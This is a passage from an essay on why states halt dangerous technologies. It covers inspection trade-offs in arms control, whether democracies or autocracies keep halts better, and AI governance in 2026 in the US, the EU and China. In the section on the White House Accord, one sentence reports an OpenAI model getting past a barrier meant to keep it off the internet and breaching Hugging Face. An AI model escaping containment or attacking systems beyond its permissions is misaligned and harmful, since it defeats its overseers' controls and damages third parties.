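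South Africa also gave inspectors more access than the rules required. According to Asterisk, a country under a basic safeguards agreement declares which materials and sites it will open, and the IAEA can't impose conditions the country hasn't accepted. North Korea and Iraq had both concealed nuclear work despite such agreements. South Africa invited the inspectors to go anywhere at any time, within reason. A government with something to hide would have found that invitation risky, so the offer was some evidence of sincerity.

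### When inspection reveals too much

Rivals seldom grant the access that could make a halt believable. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side often endanger the other. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector looking for forbidden missiles at a base may also learn how to attack the base.

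Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. An agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use part of that saving to reward the other for staying unarmed. The agreement holds only if the reward outweighs the temptation to cheat. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k.

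Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. S is the total saving from the agreement. W is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught, and k is what the attempt costs. A successful cheat loses the reward too, because it reveals its new weapons to bargain with them.

With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, W = 50 and k = 1, the left side is 1 + 9τ and the right side is 4, so the chance of detection must be at least one in three. If the technology improves and λ doubles to 0.2, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 9, and the required chance rises to seven in eight.

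The detection test in Avenhaus's model also sets a minimum like this one, and Coe and Vaynman add a maximum. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. Suppose that level corresponds to a 60 percent chance of detection. Any inspection scheme that detects between 33 and 60 percent of failed attempts would then satisfy both sides with the first set of numbers, but no scheme would with the second.

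Without the trade-off, an agreement would always be possible in this model, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Perfect inspection would leave the slower side no worse off than without an agreement, and both sides would save money. Coe and Vaynman therefore think that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, since a state could remove that fear by allowing full inspection.

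Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To verify this, inspectors needed access to presidential palaces, where Saddam Hussein lived, and to the security office that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these places, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. In 2003 the United States invaded to end the programmes Iraq had already suspended.

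Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Checking armies and aircraft factories would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that ministers feared inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" to friends and enemies.

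Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in very important races, but the figure doesn't measure how much an agreement would have saved if inspections had been harmless.

### How well the argument fits

The test ban fits the argument best. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that each side could detect from outside and left out those that would have required inspectors. Dislike of inspection on principle can't easily explain the Soviet position, because in 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. The argument explains less about the earlier moratorium, which also covered underground tests, had no inspectors, and lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union openly left.

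States agreed to the biological convention even though outsiders couldn't detect cheating. This doesn't contradict the model, which counts an agreement only if the parties keep it, and the Soviet Union did not. Later events fit the trade-off better. According to the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman cite, in 1991, after learning how large the Soviet programme had been, the United States turned down an opportunity for routine inspections, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. Russia refused to open its military laboratories, perhaps for the same reason or perhaps to hide forbidden work. As Iraq showed, other states can't tell the motive from a refusal.

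Coe and Vaynman's model is less able to explain why the Soviet Union did not believe the American halt. It assumes that a state which keeps its promise never looks like a cheat, though Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results. But the United States made itself look like a cheat through a deception campaign. The model also treats each state as a single actor that wants to know the truth, whereas parts of the Soviet system gained money and influence from believing that the United States was cheating.

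South Africa is a weak test of the model, which applies to states that would arm without an agreement. De Klerk gave up the weapons before joining any treaty. Still, the trade-off helps explain why he could be so open afterward. Inspectors could learn little about weapons that no longer existed, and the country faced no strong enemy likely to exploit what they saw.

Other scholars put more weight on what states want from arms control. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that it fails because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman would answer that even bitter enemies can save money by arming less. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. That motive could help explain why they wanted a test ban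 at all, while the trade-off explains which tests it covered. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise thinks that whether rivals will negotiate seriously comes before the technical problem of proving compliance without helping spies.

States can ease the trade-off between verifying a halt and protecting their secrets. In the early 1970s the superpowers agreed to limit missile launchers because satellites could count the silos without inspections on the ground. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers were harder to find from above. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any related site at any time, until its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American secrets. The 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles instead placed American inspectors at the gate of one Soviet factory, with a scanner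 that could distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide disorganisation, and that exposing it would be embarrassing but not dangerous.

A neutral body could in principle do the same for other weapons by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. After the reported CIA infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq, a government worried about its own survival would have good reason to doubt that its secrets would be kept.

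## Whether political systems differ in keeping a halt

A government that can't admit inspectors without exposing its secrets still wants rivals to believe its promise to halt a technology. Many political scientists think democracies make more credible promises because voters, courts and legislatures can hold leaders to what they have said. If so, a rival could accept less inspection from a democracy than from a dictatorship. The opposing argument is that a ruling party with no opposition can stop an industry faster and more completely. There have been too few halts on technology for statistical analysis, so most of the evidence comes from research on military threats, alliances and trade, and must be applied to halts with some care.

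### How voters, courts and legislatures could bind a leader

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a test of endurance between two leaders. At any point, either can attack, give way or escalate. Giving way brings audience costs, which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. Public escalation is therefore informative, because a leader who didn't intend to fight would be making retreat more damaging for nothing. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and Fearon expected that side to be the democracy.

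A leader who publicly promises a halt takes a similar risk. Suppose breaking the promise secretly would bring the leader a political gain of g, voters would impose a cost of a if they found out, and the chance of their finding out is d. The leader keeps the promise if

da ≥ g.

If a government would gain 10 by breaking a halt and lose 40 if caught, the chance of being caught has to be at least 0.25 to deter it. Elections are supposed to raise the penalty, and a free press is supposed to raise the chance of detection. But Potter and Baum, who analysed 35 years of military disputes, found that voters learned of foreign policy blunders only where the country had both widespread media and a robust opposition.

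Courts and legislatures can bind a leader even when voters aren't paying attention. In the best-known example, from public finance, England's early Stuart kings forced their subjects to lend to them and repaid late (North and Weingast 1989, *Constitutions and Commitment*). The Crown borrowed £111,891 for one year in 1604–05 and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and judges were independent of him. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in the next nine years. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to believe the government's promises.

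They also explain why a good reputation hadn't been enough. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but a king who may lose his throne in a war cares much less about future loans. A government that feared a rival's technological breakthrough would be in a similar position. It would be most tempted to break its halt when it cared least about its reputation, so a constraint it couldn't remove would be worth more than a record of good behaviour.

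A veto protects a promise only if the people who hold it want the promise kept. Parliament protected lenders partly because it represented people with wealth. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that adding veto points can make a government's promises to lenders more credible, but that this depends on the partisan interests in a society. A legislature dominated by members from districts that lost jobs to a halt might be the first to vote to repeal it.

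In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) uses the term "veto players" for those who must agree to a policy change. He argues that policy is harder to change when there are more of them, when they disagree more with one another, and when each is more united internally. Democracies differ greatly by this measure. Presidential systems, federations and coalition governments have several veto players, while a British-style system, in which one party normally controls parliament, has only one. A new British government could therefore repeal a statutory halt much more easily than an American president could.

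Veto players, whose agreement is needed to change a policy, protect whatever happens when nobody acts. *Veto Players Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* points out that Tsebelis's theory implies a system with many of them is less able to change its policies, which can make it more credible but can hinder it in solving new problems. Such a system will preserve a halt written into permanent law, but it may fail to adopt one in time or to renew one that expires. The American clause on edited embryos, which must be renewed every year, has probably survived because it is attached to a budget that must pass. In Taiwan, inaction favoured the halt, since the reactors' licences ran out even after legislators had deleted the deadline for closing them.

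Studies of international cooperation have found less of an advantage for democracies than these arguments suggest. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, modelled leaders who differ in how credibly they can commit, how well they can withstand a failed policy, and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. The model predicts that two democracies, or two autocracies, will cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. Leeds found evidence for this in COPDAB, a database of friendly and hostile events between states. Lai and Reiter, in *Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992*, found that after 1945 states with similar political systems were more likely to ally, but two democracies were no more likely to do so than two autocracies.

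The Cold War may explain part of this pattern, because it put most of the rich democracies on one side and the communist states on the other. Still, the pairs that matter most for a halt on a dangerous technology, such as the United States with the Soviet Union or with China, have included one democracy and one non-democracy. Neither study gives much reason to expect such a pair to keep a halt.

### Weak evidence that voters punish broken promises

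Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders preferred vague warnings to threats that would commit them to act. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said, and they cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened did not reason about American voters as the theory requires.

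Defenders of the theory can reply that historians rarely see leaders punished for bluffing because leaders who fear punishment don't bluff. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because empty threats are bad policy, and only secondarily because voters would notice the inconsistency. They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished its leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. If voters treat halts the same way, they will punish a leader for dropping one only if they wanted the halt.

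The statistical evidence that democratic threats work better has problems too. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) found that the data sets used in earlier studies contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind, and didn't properly measure whether a threat had worked. When Downes and Sechser repeated the test on a new data set of threats meant to force another state to act, democracies did no better than other states.

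Audience costs could be weaker still for a halt than for a threat, because a leader who abandons a threat may look weak, while one who ends a halt because a rival seems to be cheating may look strong. In the closest experiments, Americans judge a president who promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then joins it. Levy and colleagues argued in 2015 that voters punish this kind of inconsistency too. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated their experiment in the summer of 2021 and found that people supported that president as much as one who had behaved consistently, though they did punish a president who backed out of a military commitment. One replication doesn't settle the question, but its scenario is closer to abandoning a halt than those in most of the research on threats.

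### Autocrats who can lose their jobs

Fearon assumed that dictators have little to fear at home. Weeks replies in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that most depend on a small group of senior officials or officers who can remove them. Members of that group can act only if they can plan together without the leader finding out, and they have little reason to act if they would lose their own posts too. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

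In 1964 Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev after securing the KGB's cooperation, and nearly all of them kept their positions. Western newspapers had reported on his political troubles for years. Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung, who led what Weeks calls personalist systems, were much safer because they filled high offices with relatives and loyal associates who would have fallen with them.

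Weeks tested the idea on about 1,600 disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force, and measured how often the target responded with military action. A target that believes a threat should be less likely to resist it. When Weeks put all autocracies in one group, democracies met less resistance, as earlier studies had found. When Weeks separated the autocracies by type, single-party regimes met no more resistance than established democracies. In a typical dispute, the predicted chance that the target would resist was about 27 percent against either of these, 37 percent against military regimes, 44 percent against new democracies and 48 percent against personalist regimes.

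Downes and Sechser's criticism of the outcome measure applies to these figures too, but both studies imply that being a democracy is not enough to make a government's word more believable. A recent experiment also supports this conclusion. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a country that threatened a US base and then did nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to fall by 27 percentage points if the country was a democracy and by 30 if it was a dictatorship, a difference too small to be statistically significant. However, the respondents were members of the public, not the officials who would assess a rival's promise.

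In the period Weeks studied, China was a single-party regime whose leaders had to share power. Since then, the legislature has removed the presidency's two-term limit (in 2018), and Xi Jinping has dismissed many senior officials and generals. Weeks treats repeated purges as a sign that no group can punish the leader. Elite politics might therefore do less to make a Chinese promise credible now than the 27 percent figure implies.

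Elite audiences have another weakness when a state promises not to do something. Insiders will usually know about secret cheating, even if voters don't, but insiders may also be taking part in it. The Soviet officials best placed to object to the secret biological weapons programme included officers and scientists whose budgets depended on it. In the earlier inequality, d was close to 1 for them, but a was close to zero.

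### New leaders who never made the promise

Democracies change governments often, so one might expect their commitments to be short-lived. Voters can punish a leader for breaking a promise, but they may have elected a new leader to break a promise the last one made.

Evidence on alliances suggests that democracies keep their commitments more reliably than nondemocracies when leaders change. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 and identified leaders who came to power with support from different groups in society than their predecessors. In nondemocracies, such a change was associated with ending alliances early, but in democracies it made no difference. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies were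 also more consistent in their United Nations votes and economic sanctions. That study covers leadership changes from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. Leeds and Mattes attribute the consistency to the way democracies choose leaders and make policy, which gives a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change course.

These comparisons measure what happens when power changes hands, not how often it does. Suppose a democracy gets a government with new supporters every six years, and each time there is a 10 percent chance that it abandons a halt. Over 30 years there would be five such changes, and the chance that the halt ends would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. An autocracy with one change in 30 years and a 40 percent chance of abandonment would be about as reliable, although that one change would be four times as likely to end the halt. The autocracy's rival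 would face the risk all at once, after a long calm period.

Trade was the exception in Leeds and Mattes's study, since a leader with new supporters made a change of trade policy more likely in democracies as well. McGillivray and Smith found in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (2004) that a change of leader disrupted trade far more in autocracies, so the research is divided on trade. Halts on technology probably resemble trade policy more than alliances, because identifiable companies and regions gain or lose a great deal from a halt and lobby accordingly.

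Polarisation may also be weakening the democratic advantage, at least in the United States. In the interview *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) says that presidents increasingly use executive agreements, which don't need support from both parties and are easier to leave than treaties. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one. During the negotiations, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse the deal, and President Trump later withdrew from it. In a survey of 4,000 Americans before the 2024 election, Myrick found that people tended to approve of a response to a foreign crisis when it came from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response when it came from the other party's. A president who breaks the other party's halt may therefore lose few supporters. The rules on gain-of-function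 research have the same weakness as the Iran deal, since each new administration could replace most of the rules it inherited without asking Congress.

### What autocracies do better, and where it stops helping

Few people can delay an autocrat's order. When China cracked down on bitcoin mining in 2021, no opposition party campaigned for the miners and no independent court could suspend the crackdown. The state also owned the main electricity grids, and companies that wanted to do business there had strong reasons to obey. The world's bitcoin mining power fell to its low point about five weeks after the first announcement.

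Other Chinese halts were slow. Implanting an edited embryo became a specific crime 27 months after the first gene-edited babies were announced, and the new regulation on clinical research came into force more than seven years after the announcement. Democracies have acted quickly when they already had a suitable means of doing so. American officials needed only to withhold funding to pause new gain-of-function projects in 2014. Angela Merkel's government took Germany's oldest reactors off the grid within days of the Fukushima disaster.

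A lack of veto players makes a halt easy to impose and also easy to end. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 about two days after it announced the decision. Nobody outside the leadership had to agree, and there was no public debate to warn the Americans.

An autocratic government also depends on local officials, whose interests may differ from its own. Bitcoin mines in Xinjiang, for instance, gave local governments a buyer for spare electricity. The central government may not hear about a mine, because the officials who could report it are often the ones who allowed it. A democracy has the same conflict between levels of government, but journalists, opposition politicians and courts give its central government more independent sources of information.

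A state's control over companies can help it evade a halt as much as enforce one. The Soviet Union ran much of its germ weapons programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and no independent shareholder, union or newspaper could expose it. When a state controls the laboratories, the courts and the press, outsiders have trouble telling whether a lack of reported violations means compliance. Democracies keep secrets too. The United States ran a deception campaign about biological weapons, and a free press didn't undo its effect in Moscow.

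### Campaigns and what follows them

Chinese leaders often use campaign-style enforcement when central orders conflict with local interests. Beijing can't watch every local official all the time, so it concentrates on one problem. It sends inspectors, demands visible results and makes officials' careers depend on those results. Officials then put that problem first until the leadership turns to something else, when growth and tax revenue take priority again.

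Valerie Karplus and Mengying Wu measured this cycle in *Dynamic responses of SO₂ pollution to China's environmental inspections* (2023), using data on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants. Pollution fell while central inspection teams were visiting a province and tended to rise again after they left.

A power plant can cut its pollution for a month and then raise it again, because its equipment stays in place. The 2021 campaign against Bitcoin mining may have had a longer effect because miners who had shipped their machines to Texas could not restart as easily. George and colleagues' estimate of reduced electricity use in the mining provinces runs to July 2023, more than two years after the crackdown began. But some mining returned, and the inspection of Xinjiang's mines in December 2025 was another short, intense push.

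The legal scholar Angela Zhang describes a larger cycle in *High Wire* (2024), a book about how China regulates its big technology companies. For years regulators treated these companies leniently, because the leadership valued the growth they brought and lower officials hesitated to act against firms with powerful friends. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, days before it was due. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Once the leadership had signalled its wishes, agencies that had held back competed to show their commitment, and together they went further than a single careful regulator would have.

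In Zhang's account, bad news is slow to reach the top of such a hierarchy, so leaders discovered the economic damage late. In 2022, with growth weak and technology shares far below their peak, they began to promise support for the same companies. Zhang also calls the system volatile and fragile.

Companies that know this cycle have reason to comply visibly, keep their engineers and wait for the government to relent. But they can't be sure that it will, or that they will survive until then. The technology crackdown was an attempt to discipline an industry that leaders still wanted, so Beijing might be slower to relax a halt on something it considered dangerous. Its ban on implanting edited embryos, for example, has only become stricter.

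American officials, like Chinese ones, have overreacted to orders from the top. President Trump's 2025 order on gain-of-function research led them to suspend low-risk tuberculosis studies.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main halts. "Leakage" means activity that continued or moved elsewhere, and "checkability" means how easily an outsider could tell whether the halt was being kept.

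| Halt | Political system | Lever | Speed | Leakage | Durability | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies, China | Single party | Ministry rules, then criminal law | Specific crime 27 months after the scandal | Three known births | In force since 2003, now stricter | Low |
| Gene-edited babies, US | Democracy | Yearly budget clause | One budget | No known births | Renewed since 2015 | High for the rule, low for births |
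| Gain-of-function funding, US | Democracy | Executive policy | Immediate for new funding | 10 of 21 projects exempted; private work uncounted | First pause lasted 38 months; rules since rewritten | Moderate for grants, low for private work |
| Bitcoin mining, China | Single party | Electricity and bank cut-offs | About five weeks | At least a third of the electricity saved | Never repealed; about 12% of world mining in 2026 | Moderate |
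| Bitcoin mining, Kazakhstan | Authoritarian | Taxes and power rationing | Several years | Not measured | Mining nearly halved; tax exemptions now on offer | Moderate |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Democracy | Statute | 21 years | None at home | Timetable changed three times; exit complete | High |
| Nuclear power, Belgium | Democracy | Statute | Gradual closures | None at home | Repealed after 22 years | High |
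| Supersonic flight over land, US | Democracy | Agency regulation | Three years from proposal | None known | In force from 1973; repeal ordered in 2025 | High |
| Biological weapons, US | Democracy | Presidential decision, then treaty | About three years | None known | Kept | Low; Moscow did not believe it |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Single party | Treaty | No real halt | Large secret programme | Broken from the start | Low |
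| Nuclear testing, 1958–61 | Two democracies and a single-party state | Parallel announcements | Months | France tested in 1960 | Almost three years | High for large explosions, low for preparations |
| Nuclear weapons, South Africa | White minority rule | Dismantling | About two years | None found | Kept | Low until 1993, then high |

Only four of these halts were carried out by an authoritarian government acting alone, so a different result in one of them would change that group's success rate by 25 percentage points. The cases were also chosen because they are instructive or well documented rather than typical. An autocracy's successful secret halt might never become known. South Africa's nearly stayed unknown because its government destroyed most of the papers.

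The technologies differ as much as the governments do. Several of the democratic cases involve reactors or aircraft, which nobody can hide or easily move, while the authoritarian ones include portable machines and secret laboratories. If China had banned nuclear power and Germany had banned bitcoin mining, China's halt might well have looked more solid. Gene-edited babies are the only technology in the table that both China and a democracy have halted separately, and neither country has had a confirmed birth since He Jiankui's experiment.

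Halts also vary a great deal within each system. American halts include a funding pause that lasted 38 months and a flight ban that lasted more than half a century. China has kept and tightened one ban while letting much of another lapse in practice.

### Separating the government from its tools

Comparisons within one country are more useful here because they hold the political system roughly constant. The United States has used funding to restrict two areas of biology. Congress wrote the clause on edited embryos into the budget, and it has survived three changes of president. Executive agencies wrote most of the rules on gain-of-function research, and those have been far less stable. The difference comes from the legal instrument and how many people have to agree to change it. Public distaste for "designer babies" may also have helped the embryo clause survive, whereas gain-of-function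 research has active defenders.

Under the same ruling party, the Soviet Union largely kept the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere but secretly broke the 1972 convention on biological weapons. Other states could detect an atmospheric test from abroad but couldn't see into a laboratory, so the Soviet Union was far more likely to be caught breaking the test treaty. The two banned activities also differed in military value, because nuclear testing could continue underground.

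State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which involves finding out what is happening on its territory, staffing its agencies and getting its orders obeyed. Autocracies don't always have it, though people who point to China often credit them with it. Bitcoin mining grew in Venezuela despite a total ban, although the state was probably doing much of it. Capacity also varies within a country. China's four main Bitcoin-mining provinces were all subject to the same central policy, but electricity use didn't fall in Sichuan, where enforcement seems to have been slower.

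Apart from capacity and legal instrument, the clearest difference between political systems is in how their halts end. In Germany, Belgium and Taiwan, legislators changed the law in public votes, and American administrations published each new policy on gain-of-function research. China left its bitcoin mining ban in place but enforced it less. A rival can read about a repeal, and often about the debate beforehand, but it has to detect a lapse in enforcement from electricity use, equipment sales or an informant. There are exceptions to this pattern. American officials exempted nearly half of the affected projects from the 2014 pause without ending it, and the Soviet Union announced its return to nuclear testing. Still, the text of the law was a worse guide to bitcoin mining in China than to nuclear power in Germany.

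## What states have promised and stopped in AI so far

No government has yet stopped the training of advanced AI models. Governments have required reports and safety checks, banned some uses of AI and exchanged statements about human control. They have halted only the construction of data centres and, for a few weeks, chatbots. Past halts in biology, energy and arms suggest four questions to ask about each promise: what the text commits people to, whom it binds, what outsiders can check, and who can undo it.

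### American orders and the White House Accord

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. A company could train a model of any size as long as it told the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. As with the rules on gain-of-function research, a new president could revoke the order without anyone's consent.

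The second Trump administration has relied on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, but the government kept its terms confidential, so it gives foreign governments little reassurance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish the framework.

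The best-known American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). It followed a series of security incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model got past a barrier meant to keep it off the internet and breached the AI company Hugging Face. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026. Microsoft did not sign it, although it had joined the testing agreement in May.

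*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four commitments the companies made: to build internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and prevent cyberattacks, put a dedicated team in charge of those controls, appoint an external auditor, and form an independent board committee to read the auditor's reports. None of these commitments obliges a company to stop training a model, or to withhold one, if the auditor finds a serious fault.

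The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committee is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January.

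Anyone will be able to check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor's findings will be much harder to learn because the reports go to the company's own board. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any audit is complete.

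The accord also has no stated penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". In the inspection model, the loss from being caught therefore depends on what customers, investors or the president choose to impose. That loss may be large for a company that wants federal contracts, but no outsider can estimate it in advance.

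Reports differ on whether the accord will lead to law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. American state laws are more durable. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A president alone can't revoke a state law, but Congress could override it, and some members have tried. California's law mainly requires disclosure, so it gives a rival information about American AI without limiting that AI.

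### Europe's bans and its postponed duties

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans selling or using AI for a short list of purposes, with some exceptions. The banned purposes include scoring citizens' social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment and inferring employees' emotions at work. Only new legislation can change the list, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). That normally takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so a single election can't undo the bans as it undid Biden's order. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the ones a rival power would worry about most.

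The EU AI Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but for up to 18 months hardly anyone was enforcing them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates the start of enforcement to August 2025, when the provisions on fines began to apply. The Commission dates it to 2 August 2026, and reported in May 2026 that member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the bans.

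A company that breaks one of the EU AI Act's bans can now be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The arithmetic that applied to fare dodgers in Munich gives a rough estimate of how likely a company must be to get caught for the fine to deter it. If a large company gained 1 percent of its turnover from a banned practice and always received the maximum fine when caught, a one in seven chance of being caught would be enough. Regulators will sometimes have to rely on insiders to find violations, as Western governments did to learn about Soviet germ weapons. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool that people working with AI providers can use to report violations.

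When the Commission asked member states whether to add to the list of bans, most saw no need because they had so little experience of the existing ones. One suggested adding AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought other laws seemed to cover the danger. In May 2026, however, negotiators responded to a scandal in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had made sexual images of real people without their consent. They agreed to ban AI systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

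This ban is only partly clear-cut. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably make them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The first condition is a qualitative line of the kind Schelling thought people could hold. The second depends on how good a safeguard has to be, which regulators and courts will have to decide case by case.

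The same legislation postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Providers may sell such systems if they meet requirements on safety and fundamental rights, so the duties are not bans. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* confirms the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

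Many players in Europe could have blocked the delay, but most of them wanted it. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready, and without a delay the duties would have taken effect anyway. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the institutions adopted it in just over seven months. Parliament voted for it by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

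The missing standards were a good reason for a delay, but companies that had spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 turned out to have spent the money early, while those that had waited lost nothing. Companies may remember this as December 2027 approaches, and if enough of them wait again, governments will face the same pressure to postpone. In Kydland and Prescott's example, houses fill a flood plain in much the same way, because people expect the government to protect them once enough of them have built there.

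Europe now also has a power that could support a real halt. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them, require companies to reduce the models' risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act also lets it order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But such orders apply only within the European market, so an American developer that lost access to Europe could keep training and selling the same model elsewhere.

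### China's rules on public services

China controls generative AI, which produces text, images or video, mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

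These rules are binding, and by the end of February 2026 providers had completed filings for 796 services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. But Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Like the criminal ban on gene-edited babies, the measures apply at the last step, in this case public release, so they allow a Chinese laboratory to train a model of any size if it keeps the model to itself.

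Newer rules apply at a somewhat earlier stage. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that measures issued in March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and require expert review of some high-risk activities. These committees may face the same conflict of interest as those that review gene-editing trials.

Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* notes that China has no comprehensive AI law, though its legislature added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The seven agencies that issued the 2023 measures could loosen them without a vote in the legislature, or enforce them less, as happened with the ban on bitcoin mining. Officials who see a company's data and algorithms must keep its commercial secrets confidential, so a thorough inspection would reassure the Chinese government but not the US government.

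China has taken a broader position in its diplomacy than its domestic rules require. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and Chinese officials have repeated the phrase since. The initiative doesn't specify how to tell when control has been lost, or how to stop a system when that happens.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

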